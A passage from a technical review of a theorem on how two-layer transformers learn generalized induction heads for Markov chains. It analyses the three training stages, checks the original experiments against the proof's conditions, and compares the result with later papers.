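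$$g_i\le\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)+\tilde I_{\chi^2}\big(S^*\text{ with }h\text{ replaced by }i\big)\le2\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)-\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}.$$

The information gap thus keeps each head's own distance ahead of the alternatives, just as it kept $S^*$ ahead in the first stage. In the XOR chain at $q=0.2$, head 1's own distance has a value of 0.18, while a distance of three has a value of at most 0.122, since $\{2,3\}$ scores 0.032.

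The growth is self-reinforcing. As long as head $h$ attends most to its own distance, the lead of that distance over every other increases, and so does its share of the attention. These are the same conditions that the argument needs at the next moment, so the process never reverses. It does slow down, however. If $u=w^{(h)}_{-h}-w^{(h)}_{-i}$ is the lead over distance $i$, the proof gives

$$\partial_t u\ge\tfrac12\,a\,\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}\,\sigma^{(h)}_{-i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^{(h)}_{-i}=\sigma^{(h)}_{-h}\,e^{-u}.$$

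The push to remove attention from the wrong distance weakens as less attention remains there. Combining the two relations shows that $e^u$ grows at least in proportion to time, so the misplaced attention falls at least as fast as $1/t$. This is the polynomial rate in the theorem, whereas Stage I has an exponential rate. The combined copying error of the selected heads, measured by $1-\prod_{h\in S^*}(\sigma^{(h)}_{-h})^2$, falls to $1/L$ within a time of order $L/(a(0)\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2})$.

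Heads outside $S^*$ have almost no effect on the output, and the theorem gives no guarantee about them. In the XOR chain at $q=0.1$, where $S^*=\{3\}$, only head 3 sharpens. Heads 1 and 2, which attend to the true parents, receive almost no gradient.

### Stage III: attention shifts to the matches

Every similarity is now within about $2/L$ of 1 for a match and of 0 for a non-match, and only $a$ changes. The growth rate of $a$ is $\mathbb E[\sum_l\alpha_l\kappa_l s_l]$, the expected total credit of the matching positions.

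Take a history with long-run frequency $\mu$. The network outputs the blend described in the previous section, which gives the overall frequencies a weight of $r=1/(1+\mu(e^a-1))$. The matching positions together receive $\mu e^a r$ of the attention. Their average credit is the chi-squared distance between the blend and the distribution that follows this history, which contains a factor of $r^2$ because the remaining error is proportional to $r$. This gives

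$$\partial_t a\approx\mathbb E\big[\mu\,e^a\,r^3J\big],\qquad J=\sum_k\frac{\big(\mu^\pi(k\mid X_{-S^*})-\mu^\pi(k)\big)^2}{y(k)},$$

where $y(k)$ is the blend's probability for token $k$.

When $a$ is small, $r\approx1$ and $\partial_t a\approx\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)\,e^a$, so $a$ accelerates as it grows. When $a$ is large, the matches already have nearly all the attention and $r\approx e^{-a}/\mu$. The squared error then shrinks like $e^{-2a}$, and $\partial_t a\approx Ke^{-2a}$ for a constant $K$ that depends on the data. Under this second law, $e^{2a}$ grows at the constant rate $2K$, which means that

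$$a(t)\approx\tfrac12\log\big(2K(t-t_0)+e^{2a(t_0)}\big).$$

This is logarithmic growth, where each additional unit of $a$ takes about $e^2\approx7.4$ times as long as the last.

The theorem as stated in the preprint gives the slow speed as $1/a$ instead. This must be a mistake, because a speed of $1/a$ would make $a$ grow like $\sqrt t$, but Chen and colleagues derive $e^{-2a}$ in the proof and call the growth logarithmic. The proof also has $K/2$ where it should have $2K$, which affects the time needed but not the shape of the curve.

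For the XOR chain at $q=0.2$, the two laws are $0.09e^a$ and $9e^{-2a}$. The table compares them with the full formula.

| $a$ | Speed from the full formula | $0.09e^a$ | $9e^{-2a}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.0024 | 4.9 | 0.0030 |
| 6 | 0.000053 | 36 | 0.000055 |

The speed peaks at only about 0.095, near $a=0.45$, so there is hardly any acceleration in this example. With $\gamma=0.2$, the proof's conditions for the two laws cover only values of $a$ below about 0.04 and above about 6. Between these values, the proof gives no simple law for the speed.

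Chen and colleagues describe the three stages as exponentially fast, polynomially fast and logarithmically slow. They expect this difference in speed to produce the same stages when all the weights train together. But the labels describe the shape of each curve and give little indication of how long each stage lasts. If $a(0)=L^{-3/2}$ and only $L$ varies, the first stage takes time of order $L^{3/2}\log L$, the second $L^{5/2}$ and the third only $L^{1/4}$. The tiny starting value of $a$ slows the first two stages, whose gradients are proportional to it, but barely affects the third. If $a$ were free to change from the start, it would leave that value almost immediately, so the proof depends on holding it fixed.

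### How close the network gets to the GIH

The analysis follows $a$ only up to $(\log L)/8$. The approximations in Stage III have an error of about $L^{-1/2}$, so the proof guarantees that $a$ keeps growing only while its speed, of order $e^{-2a}$, is larger than this error. At $a=(\log L)/8$ the speed is still of order $L^{-1/4}$, which is much larger than the error when $L$ is large. The stopping point is therefore a limit of the proof, and $a$ may well keep growing beyond it.

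A separate lemma compares the network at this point with the GIH. With high probability, their predictions differ by a total of at most order

$$a\,\Delta+\frac{e^{-a}}{\mu_{\min}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the error left over from the first two stages, at most about $2/L$, and $\mu_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarest history on $S^*$. The second term comes from attention that still goes to non-matching positions. It is much the larger of the two, and at $a=(\log L)/8$ it gives the $L^{-1/8}$ bound.

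At that value of $a$, a matching position weighs $e^a=L^{1/8}$ times as much as a non-matching one. This is only 1.8 times for a prompt of 100 tokens, and 10 times for a prompt of 100 million. In the XOR chain at $q=0.2$, the GIH would give the likelier next token a probability of about 80%. If we replace counts with long-run frequencies, the network at the end of the analysis gives that token 55% when $L$ is 100 and 71% when $L$ is 100 million. It would reach 79% only when $L$ is about $3.5\times10^{16}$.

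The theorem therefore shows that the trained network approaches the GIH as prompts get longer, not that training at a fixed prompt length eventually reaches it. Chen and colleagues remark that the network becomes exactly the GIH when $a$ goes to infinity, but this requires the similarities to be exact. The first two stages leave small errors in them, and a large enough $a$ would magnify these errors until the network attended only to the positions with the highest similarity, instead of averaging over all the matches.

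## Testing the theorem against its experiments and later work

Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, one training the weights in stages and the other training them all together. Both used a vocabulary of three tokens, prompts of 100 tokens, and chains in which each token depends on the tokens one and two places back. The model had three heads, each with a window of three positions, and used sets of at most two heads. They drew 10,000 random chains, 9,000 for training and 1,000 for validation.

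They drew each row of each kernel from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that sum to one. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how even the probabilities are. They set $\alpha$ to 0.01, at which about 91% of rows give a single token more than 99% of the probability. The two previous tokens therefore nearly always determine the next one, and since there are only nine pairs of tokens, most sequences soon settle into a repeating cycle of at most nine tokens.

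### Training in stages

In the staged run, each head started with a score of 3 for its own distance and 0.01 for the other two. Every FFN weight $c_S$ and the second-layer weight $a$ started at 0.01. Chen and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent, with 2,000 passes over the data for the FFN, 50,000 for the positional scores and 5,000 for $a$.

The set $\{1,2\}$ came to dominate the FFN within a few passes. Heads 1 and 2 then learned to copy the two parents, while head 3 stayed close to its starting point, as the theorem predicts for a head outside $S^*$. In the last stage, $a$ rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

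All of this agrees with the theorem, but $\{1,2\}$ is both the parent set and, according to Chen and colleagues, the highest-scoring set. The run therefore can't test the theorem's most distinctive prediction, that training selects the highest-scoring set rather than the parent set. The XOR chain at $q=0.1$ could separate the two, because there the theory predicts $\{3\}$, but they report no such experiment.

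Chen et al. also tested the trained network on prompts of 10 to 1,000 tokens from less predictable chains, with $\alpha$ equal to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The loss mostly fell as prompts grew longer, though at $\alpha=0.2$ it rose slightly just past the training length of 100 before falling again. A rule that counts matches should improve with prompt length, since longer prompts contain more matches. But the test chains had the same two parents as the training chains, so the distances stored in the weights were still correct.

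### Training everything at once

The second experiment used a fuller network. Chen and colleagues gave the first layer query, key and value matrices, added a copy of the layer's input to its output, and normalized the result in a more standard way. They trained all the weights together for 10,000 passes.

A wrong set, $\{2,3\}$, led at first, but $\{1,2\}$ later overtook it and the loss dropped sharply. By the end, $\{1,2\}$ held about 0.6 of the share and two other sets held about 0.2 each. The first two heads focused on the true parents, and $a$ followed a curve like the one in the staged run.

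The early lead of $\{2,3\}$ could not occur in the theorem's first stage. If all sets start with equal weights, $S^*$ leads from the first moment, because the ratio of its weight to every other set's only grows. The data probably explain the difference. If a kernel is fully deterministic, with $x_l=f(x_{l-2},x_{l-1})$, the tokens two and three places back determine the token one place back, and therefore the next token. Every pair in a repeating cycle is equally common, so $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ have exactly the same score. The kernels in the experiments are close to this case, so the two sets nearly tie, and a small disturbance could put the wrong one ahead.

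The query and key matrices stayed near their starting value of 0.001 times the identity, while the first head's value matrix grew to about 0.07 times the identity. Chen and colleagues take this as support for leaving these matrices out of the theorem. The evidence is weak for the query and key matrices because each one's gradient is proportional to the other, and both started small.

### How far the runs are from the proof's conditions

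Neither run meets the theorem's conditions. The table shows what those conditions require for three heads and a window of three in the most favourable case, where every set except $S^*$ scores zero.

| Condition | Theorem | Staged run | Joint run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of each head's own distance at the start | at least 5.15 | 2.99 | 0.99 |
| Attention on that distance | at least 98.9% | 91% | 57% |
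| Smallest probability in any kernel | above a fixed $\gamma>0$ | no such bound | no such bound |
| Weights in training | one group at a time | one group at a time | all together |

If the information gap is only 10% of the highest score, each head needs to start with 99.9% of its attention on its own distance. The proof adds some of this strictness for convenience, but removing it lowers the best-case requirement only to 93.5%, which is still above the staged run's 91%.

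The condition on $\gamma$ fails by a wide margin. At $\alpha=0.01$, more than half of the probabilities in the kernels are below one in ten billion, and a Dirichlet distribution can produce values arbitrarily close to zero. The condition on fading influence fails too, because when a sequence repeats a cycle almost perfectly, its starting point in the cycle can keep affecting it for arbitrarily long.

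The XOR chain at $q=0.2$ satisfies both conditions on the data, but only for very long prompts. With all hidden constants set to one, the main length condition for the first two stages requires about 3.4 million tokens, or about 1 million without the spectral-gap factor. The condition for the third stage requires more than $10^{33}$ tokens.

These conditions are sufficient, but the experiments suggest that they are far from necessary. Training still found the parents with prompts of 100 tokens, less sharply focused attention heads and nearly deterministic chains. The behaviour therefore plausibly extends well beyond the proof, but the experiments do not test the regime that the proof covers.

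### Whether the stages would order themselves

Chen and colleagues expect the three stages to occur in the same order in joint training because their speeds differ, but they derived those speeds with the other weights fixed. The result is different when $a$ and the FFN train together.

Assume that the heads already copy perfectly. While $a$ is small, the gradients from the staged proof become

$$\partial_t a\approx\bar I=\sum_S p_S\,\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S),\qquad \partial_t\log\frac{c_{S^*}^2}{c_S^2}\approx\frac{4a}{C_D}\big(\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S^*)-\tilde I_{\chi^2}(S)\big).$$

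The first speed is the average score of the sets, weighted by their shares, and does not depend on $a$. So $a$ grows steadily even from a tiny starting value and reaches 1 after a time of about $1/\bar I$. The FFN's speed is proportional to $a$, so selection starts slowly and accelerates. If the shares have not changed much by the time $a$ reaches 1, the logarithm of the ratio between $S^*$ and its closest rival has grown by about

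$$\frac{2\,\Delta\tilde I_{\chi^2}}{C_D\,\bar I}.$$

The order therefore depends on $C_D$, the sum of the squared FFN weights. For the XOR chain at $q=0.2$ with seven equal weights, $\bar I\approx0.031$ and the gap is 0.025. If every weight starts at 0.01, as in the staged run, then $C_D=0.0007$, and $S^*$ leads its rival by a factor of 100 when $a$ is only about 0.05. If every weight starts at 1, then $C_D=7$, and $S^*$ leads by a factor of only about 1.3 when $a$ reaches 1. Because of the normalization, the two networks make identical predictions at the start, but they go through the stages in a different order.

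The scale also affects the heads. Their gradients are proportional to $a$ but are not divided by $C_D$, so when the FFN weights are small, selection proceeds faster than sharpening. If the joint run also began with weights of 0.01, the FFN may have selected a set before the heads had sharpened, which would be consistent with the early lead of $\{2,3\}$.

If $a$ grows first, the final choice of set may change too. The score $\tilde I_{\chi^2}$ governs selection only while the output is close to the overall token frequencies. Once the network predicts better than those frequencies do, the gradient favours whichever set improves the predictions further, which may not be the set with the highest score.

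### Plateaus on the way to longer histories

The theorem assumes that the heads start at different distances, so training never has to divide the parents among them. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, study training without this assumption. They note that the staged training and starting weights of Chen and colleagues remove the plateaus they want to explain, the long periods when the loss barely falls.

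Their explanation begins with a network that gives the correct probabilities for the next token based on the last token alone. Its errors cancel when averaged over all sequences ending in that token. If a weight's effect on the prediction also depends only on the last token, changing that weight helps on some sequences and hurts equally on others, so its gradient is zero. The network temporarily stops improving, even though it would predict better with a longer history.

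Varre and colleagues constructed such weights in a two-layer attention-only transformer for every history length shorter than the true one. They proved that the gradient at these weights tends to zero as the prompt length and the scale of the weights go to infinity. Under further assumptions, the result extends to histories with gaps. It does not show whether training reaches these points or how long it stays there.

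In their experiment, they used the Adam optimizer to train two heads on chains with five tokens and two parents, using prompts of 32 tokens. Both heads first spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens, then settled on the preceding token. The loss stayed near that of a rule that matches only the preceding token until one head moved to the token two places back, when it fell again. So heads can divide the parents among themselves without being assigned to them, though here they first duplicated each other.

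The theorem's network can get stuck in a similar way if one set has the entire share, because FFN weights of zero never grow. In Chen and colleagues' joint run, the loss dropped sharply after the right set overtook a wrong one. This looks more like the transitions that Varre and colleagues describe than like the theorem's first stage.

### Proofs for joint training and for several parents

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, removed the training stages, but for a simpler task. Each prompt lists pairs of items and labels, all random vectors, then repeats one item, and the network must supply that item's label. The network has two attention layers with one head each, and all its weights start at zero and train together.

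Rotating the items, the labels or the position vectors doesn't change the distribution of the data. Muşat and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that training can move the weights in only 19 independent directions, however large the network is. In their experiments, only three of these mattered in the end. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the final item attend to its label, and the third outputs this label. Training only these three gave almost the same learning curve, though learning was slightly faster.

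They then proved that the three always emerge in the same order, after a total time that grows with the square of the context length. This timing result assumes that the other 16 directions are frozen, so it does not fully describe joint training either. The setup also has only one head per layer and one relevant item per label, so it does not cover how a model chooses between parent sets or divides work between heads.

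*What One Cannot, Two Can* lists the theorem among related work but doesn't compare results. That paper's main training proof, for chains with one parent, analyzes training in two stages, first of the positional scores and then of the second layer's scale. The scores start at zero, so the initialization doesn't favor the correct distance. Only one head is trained, so the proof also doesn't have to break symmetry between heads.

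An appendix extends the analysis to several parents under strong restrictions. It fixes one of two first-layer heads at its intended solution, an equal average of the last $k$ tokens, and trains only the positional scores of the other. The conclusion is that the trained head also learns to average $k$ tokens equally. Such an average records which tokens occurred but not their order, so the histories 0 1 and 1 0 give the same result.

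For two parents and binary tokens, the appendix assumes a form of reversibility that makes any three-token run $abc$ as common as $bca$. It follows that 0 1 and 1 0 give the same probabilities for the next token, so losing their order doesn't matter, but the theorem covers only chains where order is irrelevant. The version for any number of parents makes two assumptions that no chain with two or more parents and at least two tokens can meet together. It requires every block of $k$ tokens to be reachable from every other, and the chain of blocks to be reversible, so that any step between two blocks can also happen backwards. With $k=2$, the block 0 0 can lead to 0 1, but 0 1 can never lead back to 0 0, because the next block has to start with 1.

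None of these papers proves that training all the weights together learns several parents. The theorem of Chen and colleagues still covers the most parents, while Muşat and colleagues go furthest in analyzing joint training.

### Exact counting and smoothing

D'Angelo and colleagues question the theorem's target, the GIH. They group the theorem with analyses in which attention becomes so sharp that only exact matches count. That description fits the GIH, but not the network at the end of the training the proof covers.

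How much this matters depends on the data. If the rows of the kernel are independent Dirichlet draws, the best possible predictor adds $\alpha$ to the number of times each token has followed the current history, then normalizes. With three tokens and $\alpha=0.01$, as in the training data of Chen and colleagues, it gives the token that followed a single match a probability of $1.01/1.03$, or 98%. The GIH would assign 100%, which is nearly right. With five tokens and $\alpha=0.5$, as in the experiment of Varre and colleagues, the best prediction after one match is only $1.5/3.5$, or 43%, so the GIH's 100% would be far too high. The paper's experiments therefore use data that suit exact counting unusually well.

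D'Angelo and colleagues also trained transformers on chains where the next-symbol probabilities after a long history vary around those after its most recent part. Partial matches are informative in such chains, and the trained networks performed as well as or better than classical count-based methods. The network in the theorem cannot use partial matches, but the jointly trained network of Chen and colleagues could use them to some extent, because it kept about 0.4 of the share on other sets.
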